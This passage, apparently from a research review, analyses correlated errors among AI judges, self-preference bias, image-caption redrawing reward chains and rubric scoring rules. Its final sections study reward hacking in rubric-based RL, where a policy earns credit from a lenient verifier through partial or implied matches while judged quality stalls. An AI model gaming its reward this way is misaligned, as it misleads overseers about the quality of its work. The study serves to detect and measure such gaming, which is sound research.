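Both error models can also apply within one chain. If the redrawing chain flips 25% of pairs and a later component reads only its labels, with a 10% error rate, then the final flip rate e satisfies 1 − 2e = 0.5 × 0.8, so e is 30%.

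### When components make the same mistakes

Suppose two models check the same false claim, and let p_1 and p_2 be their probabilities of accepting it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that both accept it as

p_1 p_2 + ρ √(p_1(1 − p_1)) √(p_2(1 − p_2)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%, and the highest possible value is 5%, when the better model makes only mistakes that the other also makes. A second check can therefore be worth much less than its accuracy suggests.

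In a yes/no chain, correlation has the opposite effect on the final verdict. If two stages each flip 10% of verdicts independently, the final verdict is wrong 18% of the time. If the flips have a correlation of 0.5, it is wrong 9% of the time, because they coincide and cancel more often.

Such cancellation is harmful in a redrawing chain, because the chain exists to score the caption. Suppose web captions often label alligators as crocodiles, and the captioner and decoder both learned from them. The captioner labels an alligator a crocodile, the decoder draws an alligator when given the word "crocodile", and the redrawing matches the photograph. The wrong caption gets a high score because both models learned the same mistake. A decoder that had learned the correct names would have drawn a crocodile, and the mismatch with the photograph would have lowered the score.

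Rubric chains can have the same problem. A model that has learned a medical myth may write it into a criterion, and a verifier with similar training data may then credit answers that repeat it. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a generator and a judge from the same model family often share knowledge gaps, so their errors can reinforce each other.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and those of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time in the group of 71 and 42% in the group of 349. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate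 models, even when they had different developers and architectures.

Random choice is a generous baseline, since some wrong options attract everyone. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for which wrong options each model tends to choose. It also finds partly shared errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, but on only 46 questions, and not every comparison was statistically significant. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the practical effect more clearly. At least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

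### Judges that favour models like themselves

A judge without an answer key tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which were right on questions the judges got wrong.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves, using nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 hard questions. Each model answered every question in both multiple-choice and free-text form. The researchers measured similarity from the multiple-choice answers, adjusting for accuracy, and the judges marked the free-text answers from their own knowledge. The correlation between a judge's marks and a model's similarity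 to it averaged 0.84. Better models earn higher marks legitimately, so the researchers also controlled for accuracy when calculating the correlations, which fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

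Models can favour their own outputs even when the criteria are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or code passes a test. On the coding tasks, GPT-5 was about twenty times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so this ratio compares rare events. The effect was much weaker for simple writing instructions, where eleven of twelve judges leaned towards their own outputs but only two did so significantly. A plausible reason for the difference is that a model overlooks the same bugs when checking code as when writing it. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

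### How much a second opinion adds

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the variance that remains when k judges average their scores. If each judge's bias has variance σ² and any two biases have correlation ρ, the average has variance

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

The variance stays above ρσ² however large k becomes. A panel of k judges removes bias about as well as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges would. In Arbuzov's example, twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges, while their random noise falls to 29% of one judge's. The panel is therefore more consistent than a single judge but almost as biased. Five redrawings by one decoder are the limiting case because they share all of its biases.

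Measured correlations are lower than 0.9 but still reduce how much information extra judges add. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges from five small open models with two prompts each. On 1,133 response pairs with trusted labels, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93% on a subset of 400 pairs, but their errors were more correlated, at 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

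In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate logically, on 1,000 items with 100 human annotations each. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to reach about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are disagreements with annotators who were themselves divided. But Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only about 7% of the shortfall.

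Choosing a second model from another family helps less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by training simple classifiers, called probes, on their internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Hossain and colleagues gained more independence by mixing strong and weak judges, but the weak judges' much lower accuracy limited the benefit. Adding five open judges to six frontier judges doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, yet its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

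Shared training data is a plausible but unproven cause of these correlations. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of judge that were wrong in the same places. It lists shared training as one possible explanation, along with overly literal reading, conventions the rubric left unstated and disagreement among the human raters, but its data cannot separate them. These studies also concern text, and none compared a captioner with an image generator, so the correlations in a redrawing chain could be higher or lower.

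Agreement between components doesn't show whether errors add up, multiply or cancel. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that an error common to all judges does not affect how much they disagree. If every judge overrates a response by the same amount, the differences between their scores stay the same, so detecting the error requires outside evidence such as human labels.

### When every check has to pass

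A rubric's checks usually run in parallel, and the effect of a false negative depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. If a response must pass every check, one wrong rejection fails a good response. If check i accepts a good response with probability t_i and the checks err independently, all of them accept it with probability t_1 · t_2 · … · t_n. Ten such checks that each wrongly reject 5% of good responses together accept about 60% of them (0.95¹⁰), and twenty accept about 36%.

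That calculation for ten checks comes from *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which also tested it. In a task that involved grading security reports, multiplying the checks' pass rates predicted the overall pass rate for correct reports to within two percentage points. If the checks had wrongly rejected the same reports, more correct reports would have passed than the product predicts. Correlated errors are therefore less damaging in a chain of checks like this one than in a panel of judges.

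Asgari and colleagues also applied all-must-pass lists of general checks to two sets of texts that people had labelled. SummEdits contains summaries, and RAGTruth contains responses based on source documents. J is calculated here from their two rates:

| Dataset and number of checks | Good texts passed | Flawed texts caught | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEdits, 3 | 86.3% | 77.4% | 0.64 |
| SummEdits, 10 | 76.7% | 83.6% | 0.60 |
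| RAGTruth, 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% | 0.70 |
| RAGTruth, 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% | 0.52 |
| RAGTruth, 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% | 0.36 |

On RAGTruth, going from three checks to ten rejected another 36% of the good responses and caught hardly any more flawed ones. On SummEdits, the extra checks caught almost enough additional flaws to make up for the good responses they rejected.

A more lenient rule can pass many more correct responses. For one model-written rubric in the security task, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. But allowing a failure also lets through responses with a flaw that only one check detects. Suppose that one of ten checks catches a serious flaw 90% of the time, and that each check wrongly rejects 5% of responses without the flaw it looks for. Requiring all ten checks to pass accepts 60% of good responses and 6% of flawed ones, for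 a J of 0.54. Allowing one failure accepts 91% of good responses but also 66% of flawed ones, and J drops to 0.25.

Averaging replaces the pass or fail with the share of checks that the response satisfies. A wrong rejection then costs a tenth of the score, and if every response suffers such rejections at the same rate, the expected loss cancels when the chain compares two responses. In the same invented example, comparing one good response with one flawed response gives:

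| Rule | Good response wins | Flawed response wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten checks must pass | 56% | 3% | 41% |
| Average of ten checks | 67% | 8% | 25% |

Averaging orders more pairs correctly but also produces more flips. All-must-pass produces fewer flips because it leaves many pairs tied, usually by rejecting both responses. Averaging also lets a response with a serious flaw, such as a dangerous dose, earn 0.9 if it passes the other nine checks.

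*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a compromise called ProRubric. It groups related criteria into dimensions, and a response must meet every criterion in a dimension to earn that dimension's credit. Each dimension also has a failure clause, which cancels the credit if the response does something like delaying urgent care, whatever else it contains. The reward is the sum of the credits, so a wrong rejection removes the credit for one dimension instead of the whole reward. But a response can still make up for a failed dimension by doing well on the others.

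## How large are the errors in image-and-text chains, and which component causes them?

The flip rates given so far for redrawing chains were illustrative. Bahng and colleagues measured how often their chain agrees with existing preference labels, using 1,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. RLHF-V and POVID contain pairs of texts about a picture, and the other three contain pairs of pictures generated from a prompt. The table includes the three reward models trained on the chain's labels.

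| Dataset | Raw chain | Trained on caption pairs | Trained on picture pairs | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 58.6% | 63.9% | 57.1% | 66.5% |
| POVID | 61.2% | 65.6% | 78.2% | 63.8% |
| HPDv2 | 60.5% | 66.5% | 68.3% | 67.7% |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 59.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% | 65.8% |
| ImageRewardDB | 54.5% | 60.2% | 60.2% | 61.3% |

Random guessing would match half of the labels. The raw chain disagrees with the labels on between 38.8% and 45.5% of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, sampling error is about three points either way, so the chain's 54.5% agreement on ImageRewardDB is barely distinguishable from chance. The jointly trained reward model agrees with the labels more often than the raw chain on every dataset, by 2.6 to 7.9 points. Bahng and colleagues write that the jointly trained model has the highest average, 65%, but in their own figures the model trained on picture pairs averages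 66%, because of its unusual result on POVID.

Bahng and colleagues also collected preferences from GPT-4o, which agreed with about 60% of the labels in the two text datasets but only 24.8% of those in ImageRewardDB. Random mistakes cannot push agreement that far below half. Perhaps GPT-4o called many pairs a tie, and each tie counted as a disagreement.

### What the labels measure

The two text datasets contain little information about taste. For *RLHF-V* (2023), people corrected the hallucinated parts of a model's response, and the corrected version became the winner of each pair. The responses average 64.4 words, with 2.65 corrected segments, so the two texts in a pair are nearly identical. The chain can distinguish them only if the corrected details change the redrawing.

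POVID contains no human preference labels, although Bahng and colleagues list it among their human datasets. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, 2024) used 17,000 existing answers as the preferred responses and had GPT-4V plant mistakes, such as invented objects and wrong colours, in copies of them. Agreement with POVID therefore measures how well a judge detects planted errors.

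A preference for short texts may also raise scores on POVID. In Zhou and colleagues' captioning example, the planted error, a mention of fishing poles, lengthens the answer from about 90 words to about 105. The reward model trained on picture pairs, which tends to prefer shorter captions, scores 78.2%, while the joint model, which tends to prefer longer ones, scores 63.8%. If most planted errors add words, part of this gap comes from length preference rather than accuracy.

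### How much of the gap is human disagreement?

People often disagree about which of two pictures is better, so even a perfect judge would not match every label. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), two annotators preferred the same picture 65.3% of the time. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports an average agreement of 78.1% on HPDv2, but the rate varied widely with the models being compared. Annotators agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker model, but on only 62.1% of those between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2.

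It is tempting to treat 65.3% as the most that any judge could score on ImageRewardDB, but two annotators disagree whenever either one departs from the majority view. A perfect judge would disagree with a label only when that one annotator does. Suppose each annotator matches the majority preference with probability h, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree at a rate H, and a judge that matches the majority with probability a agrees with single labels at a rate A, where

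2H − 1 = (2h − 1)² and 2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2h − 1).

Solving these equations for the two datasets gives the following estimates:

| | ImageRewardDB | HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one annotator | 78% | 87% |
| Accuracy of the raw chain | 58% | 64% |
| Accuracy of the joint reward model | 70% | 74% |

Label noise therefore explains only about four points of the raw chain's shortfall. The estimate for HPDv2 passes a rough check, since Wu and colleagues found that one person matches the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. The estimate for ImageRewardDB fails because Xu and colleagues report that one annotator matches the majority only 53.9% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with independent errors.

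*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) has no directly comparable figure. It found that human experts predicted users' choices with 68.0% accuracy. But its scoring rule gives half a point when only the label or only the prediction is a tie, and random guesses score 56.8% under that rule. The experts also didn't know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt.

Some of the remaining disagreement arises because Wu and colleagues' annotators ranked pictures on visual appeal as well as fit with the prompt, and the chain isn't designed to judge appeal. Even so, the raw chain compares poorly with CLIP, a model that needs much less computation. CLIP places images and texts in one vector space, so it can score a picture against its prompt without redescribing either. Wu and colleagues measured its accuracy at 65.1% on HPDv2 and 57.1% on ImageReward's test set, slightly above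 the raw chain's figures, though on different samples of pairs.

### Swapping one component at a time

To see which components matter, Bahng and colleagues replaced them one at a time and trained a new reward model on the resulting labels each time. They tested each reward model on DetailCaps-4870, which compares detailed captions, and on GenAI-Bench, which compares pictures generated from 1,600 prompts. The figures are the percentages of pairs that the reward model ordered the same way as the benchmark. Because the scoring method allows for ties, random guessing would not score exactly 50%.

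| Component | Choice | DetailCaps-4870 (captions) | GenAI-Bench (pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image similarity metric | DreamSim | 58.02 | 53.49 |
| | CLIP | 57.90 | 53.30 |
| | LPIPS | 53.16 | 52.97 |
| Image decoder | Stable Diffusion 3 | 58.02 | 53.49 |
| | FLUX.1-schnell | 56.54 | 53.19 |
| | SDXL-Turbo | 56.42 | 54.83 |
| Text similarity metric | SBERT | 51.74 | 55.20 |
| | CLIP | 49.00 | 54.92 |
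| | BERTScore | 47.27 | 55.52 |
| Redescribing model | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.74 | 55.20 |
| | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 52.80 | 53.09 |
| | InternVL2-26B | 57.21 | 54.46 |

The first two components belong to the chain that labels captions. In that chain, replacing DreamSim with LPIPS lowers the caption benchmark score by almost five points, while replacing the decoder lowers it by at most 1.6. CLIP and DreamSim perform almost equally well. LPIPS responds mainly to visual structure, but even a perfect caption doesn't specify the exact layout, so LPIPS probably favors redrawings that happen to arrange their objects like the photograph.

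The other two components belong to the chain that labels pictures. The largest change comes from using InternVL2-26B to redescribe the pictures, which raises the caption score by 5.47 points. Bahng and colleagues attribute this gain to InternVL2-26B's stronger language model. The result is harder to interpret because the chain labels only pictures, and the same swap lowers the picture score by 0.74 points. If LLaVA's hallucinations were the main cause of wrong picture labels, a model that describes pictures better should have raised that score.

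The reference scores may explain part of the difference. DetailCaps-4870 uses the mean of scores from GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro instead of human scores, and these models can hallucinate or overvalue certain kinds of detail. A describer with the same tendencies could produce labels that match their scores without being more accurate. GenAI-Bench, which uses three human ratings per picture, shows no such gain. But it also tests a different task, so the comparison can't show whether the gain on DetailCaps-4870 comes from shared tendencies or real improvement.

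These swaps show how much the choice between available components matters, not how much error each component causes. If all three image decoders draw wooden tables by default, switching between them leaves that error in place, so the benchmark score barely changes. Each reward model also averages over many labels before the test, which hides much of the random noise a component adds. The table has one result per configuration, so differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

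### Training on the reconstruction score directly

Krestenitis and colleagues compared metrics with the chain inside the training loop, which is a harder test because the captioner can adapt to whatever the metric rewards. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B three times, changing only the similarity metric, and evaluated each version on three benchmarks. CompreCap checks a caption's objects, attributes and relations against annotated pictures. In CapsBench, a language model uses only the caption to answer yes/no questions about a picture. MMHal rates, from 0 to 6, answers to difficult questions about pictures, with low scores for hallucination.

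| Metric in the reward | CompreCap | CapsBench | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.35 | 69.70 | 3.63 |
| DreamSim | 62.09 | 72.11 | 3.71 |
| CLIP | 60.58 | 71.16 | 3.94 |
| LPIPS | 59.70 | 64.05 | 3.49 |

Training the captioner directly on LPIPS lowered its CapsBench score by 5.65 points. Its captions covered slightly more objects (74.21% against 73.10%) but described their attributes less well. In Bahng and colleagues' test, LPIPS had only produced a weaker reward model. CLIP gave the best MMHal score, but its lead over DreamSim is uncertain because that benchmark has only 96 pictures.

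The choice of decoder again mattered less. Replacing Stable Diffusion 3 with FLUX.1-schnell changed the CapsBench score from 72.11 to 72.18. For the larger Qwen2-VL-7B, using FLUX.1-dev raised the score from 76.38 to 77.25.

Qwen2-VL-7B's scores rose on two skills where the components' flaws would lead us to expect weaknesses. On another benchmark, CAPability, its score for spatial relations rose from 69.11 to 71.29, even though DreamSim is fairly insensitive to left-right flips. Its score for reading text in pictures rose from 96.99 to 97.88, even though image generators often struggle with written text. The spatial score is an average over many kinds of relation, so it could still hide a problem with left and right.

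When the images were the same, training on fresh captions worked only slightly better than training on stored labels. With about 7,000 training images from Bahng and colleagues' dataset, fresh captions raised Qwen2-VL-7B's CapsBench score from 74.17 to 74.47, while DPO on eight stored pairs per image raised it to 74.41. The difference was larger on CAPability, where the model scored 71.89 with fresh captions and 71.11 with DPO. Qwen2-VL-7B's CapsBench score of 76.38 came from training on about 83,000 images.

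### What a fixed seed does to scatter and bias

The fixed seed that Krestenitis and colleagues use for each image cancels part of the decoder's noise. To see how much, let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in one caption's reward, and r the correlation between the noise in two captions' rewards. The scatter in their margin is

σ√(2(1 − r)).

With σ = 0.04, the scatter is 0.057 for independent seeds. Sharing a seed reduces the scatter to 0.040 if r is then 0.5, and to 0.025 if r is 0.8. Sharing probably helps most for captions that differ by a few words.

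With a fixed seed, the remaining noise no longer varies. The same caption of the same photograph always leads to the same lucky or unlucky redrawing, so repeated training on that photograph would reinforce the accident as if it were a real difference in quality. Krestenitis and colleagues limited this risk by going through the photographs only once. These accidents should also differ between photographs and largely average out. Averaging does not reduce errors that the decoder makes under every seed, such as a default material or a misdrawn detail.

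### Averaging and filtering

Bahng and colleagues averaged the raw chain's scores over several redrawings. Its accuracy on DetailCaps-4870 levelled off at around five redrawings and never reached that of their reward models. With one redrawing, the raw chain scores 56.46, and the reward model trained on its caption labels scores 58.02. Seed noise therefore accounts for less than 1.6 points of the chain's error on this benchmark. Most of the error must come from other sources, including flaws in the reference scores.

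Filtering removes labels instead of improving them. Without filtering, the score of the reward model trained on caption pairs drops from 58.02 to 57.28 on DetailCaps-4870 and from 53.49 to 51.92 on GenAI-Bench. Bahng and colleagues found that filtering helped more in best-of-n selection, and suggest that discarding noisy pairs matters more as the pool of candidates grows. A larger pool contains more candidates that a faulty reward model might overrate.

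The experiment switches off all three filtering rules together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum-margin rule. That rule removes only labels that are nearly random. Pairs with a wide but misleading margin, like the red and blue birds, stay in the data.

### Why the reward model beats its own labels

The joint reward model outperforms the raw chain that labeled its training data, scoring 60.50 against the chain's 56.46 on DetailCaps-4870 and 55.52 against 52.52 on GenAI-Bench.

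The reason is that the reward model cannot reproduce mistakes that it has no way to predict. Suppose the chain flips a share e of the pairs of a certain kind, in which one caption names more of the visible objects, for example. With enough data, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model separates the better caption from the worse by

r_better − r_worse = ln((1 − e)/e).

If e is 40%, the difference is about +0.41, and the reward model orders all such pairs correctly even though only 60% of the labels were right. If e is 60%, the difference is −0.41, and it orders all of them wrongly. Training therefore removes labeling errors that affect a minority of similar pairs, but spreads errors that affect a majority to all of them.

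HPS v2, a model trained on human choices, predicts preferences on HPDv2 with 83.3% accuracy, above the 78.1% agreement between individual people. Wu and colleagues give the same explanation, that the model learns the average preference of many annotators.

The effect of training set size supports this explanation. When Bahng and colleagues trained the reward model on only 1,000 images, it scored 52.86 on DetailCaps-4870, well below the raw chain. It overtook the chain only when trained on the full set of about 7,600 images.

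Learning from comparisons also matters. A reward model trained to predict the chain's exact scores reached only 41.87. Bahng and colleagues suggest that the comparison loss captures relative preferences better. Part of the reason is probably that some photographs are hard to redraw from any caption, which lowers the scores of all their captions. That shared error cancels when two captions of the same photograph are compared, but a model that predicts exact scores has to learn it.

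The reward model has two advantages besides averaging. It starts from BLIP, a pretrained vision-language model, and keeps 70% of its transformer layers fixed, so it retains knowledge that the labels did not supply. It also scores the image and text directly, so a bad redrawing can no longer affect the result at test time.

Bahng and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels by relabelling the pairs in ImageRewardDB with their chain and training the same type of model as ImageReward, which had learned from the human labels. The model trained on the chain's labels scored 0.7 points lower than ImageReward on captions (49.96 against 50.70 on DetailCaps-4870) and 2.1 points lower on pictures (54.58 against 56.70 on GenAI-Bench). These differences are small given that the chain's labels agree with the human ones only 54.5% of the time, but both models share BLIP's knowledge, which narrows the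 gap.

Training a generator on the labels gives similar results. DPO on the caption pairs labelled by the chain raised Qwen-VL-Chat's score on DeCapBench, a test of detailed captions, from 26.47 to 30.63, while DPO on 399,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4V raised it to 28.03. GPT-4V's labels did better on MMHal, a test of hallucination, where they raised the score from 2.99 to 3.32, compared with 3.11 for the chain's labels.

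### Which biases survive

A bias survives if the reward model can predict it from the picture and the text, and if it affects enough similar pairs. Caption length meets both conditions, since the caption-trained and joint models tend to score longer captions higher. ImageReward, which was trained on human labels, and the model trained on picture pairs tend to score them lower. One version of the supplement names the caption-trained model as an exception to the preference for length, but the fuller text names the picture-trained model, which matches the figure caption.

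The difference probably comes from the training pairs. Both pictures in a pair have the same prompt, so the labels contain no direct evidence about text length. Captions in a pair vary in length, and a reward model can learn from the older captioning models' poor examples that short captions tend to be bad.

In best-of-n selection, the caption-trained and joint models choose the most comprehensive captions, while the picture-trained model chooses captions with fewer hallucinations. Training directly on the reconstruction score did not consistently lengthen captions. In Krestenitis and colleagues' experiments, captions from Qwen2-VL-7B stayed at about 385 tokens, those from the 2-billion-parameter model shrank from 209 to 203, and those from Qwen2.5-VL-3B grew from 176 to 199.

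Insensitivity to word order also persists after distillation. Winoground contains 400 examples, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. The raw chain chooses the right picture for both captions in 17.50% of examples and the joint reward model does so in 16.75%, a difference of three examples. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The reward model is much better than the chain at choosing the right caption for both pictures (43.25% against 29.00%), so distillation improves caption choice but not picture choice.

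### Later work on the same errors

Several systems from 2026 avoid redrawing the image. In *VCap* (2026), a frozen model is given the original image and rates a caption's correctness, completeness and text quality, with a reference caption as an aid. This removes the decoder's errors and adds text quality, which reconstruction does not measure, but the reward then depends on what one model detects in the image.

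Other systems replace the similarity metric with questions. By default, *CapRL++* uses eight rounds of questions for each reward to reduce its variance, as averaging over seeds does. *CapRL++* also trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on answers to questions about its pictures, and the score for rendering text rose from 34.48 to 50.29. A question can directly test a detail, such as the words on a sign, that a single similarity score for a whole description can hide.

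Questions also introduce a systematic error, because many scorers assume that the answer to every question about a faithful picture should be yes. If the prompt is for a street without cars and the question is whether there are cars, a correct picture loses credit. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Godinho Silva and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by having a model answer each question from the picture and also from the caption alone. The score depends on how well the two answers agree, with more weight on questions that the caption clearly answers.

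For image editing, *R^2LR* (2026) combines Qwen3-VL-235B's initial scores for 300,000 edited pictures with human scores for an anchor set of 20,000. This many human scores can expose errors that the machine scores repeat, which more machine scores could not do.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) uses Bahng and colleagues' chain-trained reward model as one of four measures of how faithfully generated pictures follow their prompts. All four measures favour the same method in the paper's main comparison between two methods, so the conclusion does not depend on that model alone.

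## What goes wrong when one model writes the checks and another applies them?

The model that writes the rubric can leave out something important or ask for the wrong thing, and the verifier can misapply a good criterion. Both mistakes affect the same number, so you can't tell from the reward alone which model made them.

The reward formula given earlier, the weighted share of criteria that the verifier marks as met (v_k = 1), covers only things a response should contain. Some rubrics also give negative weights to things it should avoid, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a version that handles both:

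R = [ Σ_{w_k>0} w_k v_k + Σ_{w_k<0} |w_k| (1 − v_k) ] / Σ |w_k|.

Suppose a rubric has a weight of 5 for the correct dose, 3 for advice to see a doctor, and −2 for an invented citation. A response with the correct dose, no advice and no invented citation earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the verifier mistakes a general remark about safety for advice to see a doctor, the reward rises to 1.0.

### Telling the verifier's errors from the rubric's

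*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests which model is at fault by training the same policy under different verifiers and then regrading its responses. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with a model-written rubric. Either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B supplied the rewards. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same responses, but only for evaluation. A gap between the training reward and the panel's score therefore comes from the verifier. Faults in the rubric don't show up in this comparison, because the panel uses the rubric too, so the paper also has the panel models compare responses without it.

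Before training, they checked candidate verifiers against the panel's majority vote on 1,000 prompts per domain. The figures are percentages of all criteria:

| Verifier | Agrees, medicine | Agrees, science | Wrongly accepts, medicine | Wrongly accepts, science | Wrongly rejects, medicine | Wrongly rejects, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
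| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

These shares understate how lenient GPT-4o-mini is, because most criteria were unmet. In science, the panel gave the untrained policy about 30% of the available credit. If the panel also accepted about 30% of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted roughly 28% of the unmet ones, for a Youden's J of about 0.57, and GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted about 8%, for a J of about 0.84.

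The panel also makes mistakes. On roughly 3,200 expert-labelled criteria per domain, its members scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76, but GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, within the panel's range. Some of the errors attributed to GPT-OSS-120B may therefore be the panel's.

### How much of the new credit is wrong

As the training reward rises, some of the new credit reflects better answers and some reflects mistakes by the verifier. The exploitation rate measures the share of mistakes among criteria that the policy has just started to satisfy:

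exploitation rate = Σ w_k N_k U_k / Σ w_k N_k.

The rate is the share of newly accepted criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject. N_k is 1 if the training verifier accepts criterion k now but rejected it 25 training steps earlier, and U_k is 1 if all three panel models reject it. If the newly accepted criteria have a total weight of 100 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria weighing 40, the rate is 40%. The researchers treat the rate as a lower bound because it doesn't count criteria the panel models disagree on.

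With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, earned higher panel scores in medicine under GPT-4o-mini, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

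A rise in the share of credits that are wrong doesn't by itself show that the policy is causing more errors. If wrong credits stay at 40 per interval while right ones fall from 60 to 22 because the easy improvements are used up, the share still rises from 40% to 65%.

The scores over time are clearer evidence. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained under GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the same policy improved from 0.214 to 0.293 and then lost about a fifth of that gain. The policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B ended at 0.316. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases and got a similar result,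 with reward rising while quality stalled or fell.

### What verifiers get wrong

The four runs yielded 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. GPT-5.4 described the logic of each failure in one sentence, leaving out the topic, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. One criterion from the medical rubrics can illustrate all of them. It requires the response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The responses in the table are invented:

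| Type of failure | Share of cases | A response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Partial match with a compound criterion | 36.0% | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, but never mentions dilution |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | 34.6% | States that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy, so the verifier infers the mechanism |
| Imprecise match | 29.4% | States that total blood volume rises in pregnancy |

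GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. A better verifier seems to make fewer mistakes of the same types, although some of the similarity may arise because the same models described and sorted every case.

The verifiers' most common mistake, at 32.9% of cases, was to accept a response that met only one of two required conditions. They did this even though the grading instructions told them to accept a criterion only if the response met every part of it. The rubric writer could prevent many of these mistakes by splitting compound criteria, so part of the verifiers' error rate depends on the rubric's wording.

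### A warning signal from the policy itself

Calling three frontier models for every criterion is expensive. The researchers therefore propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, draw ten responses per prompt, and measure how probable these responses are under the policy with and without the rubric:

Δ = mean[ ℓ(response | prompt) − ℓ(response | prompt, rubric) ],

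where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero when the policy, working from the prompt alone, starts to write as it does when it has the rubric.

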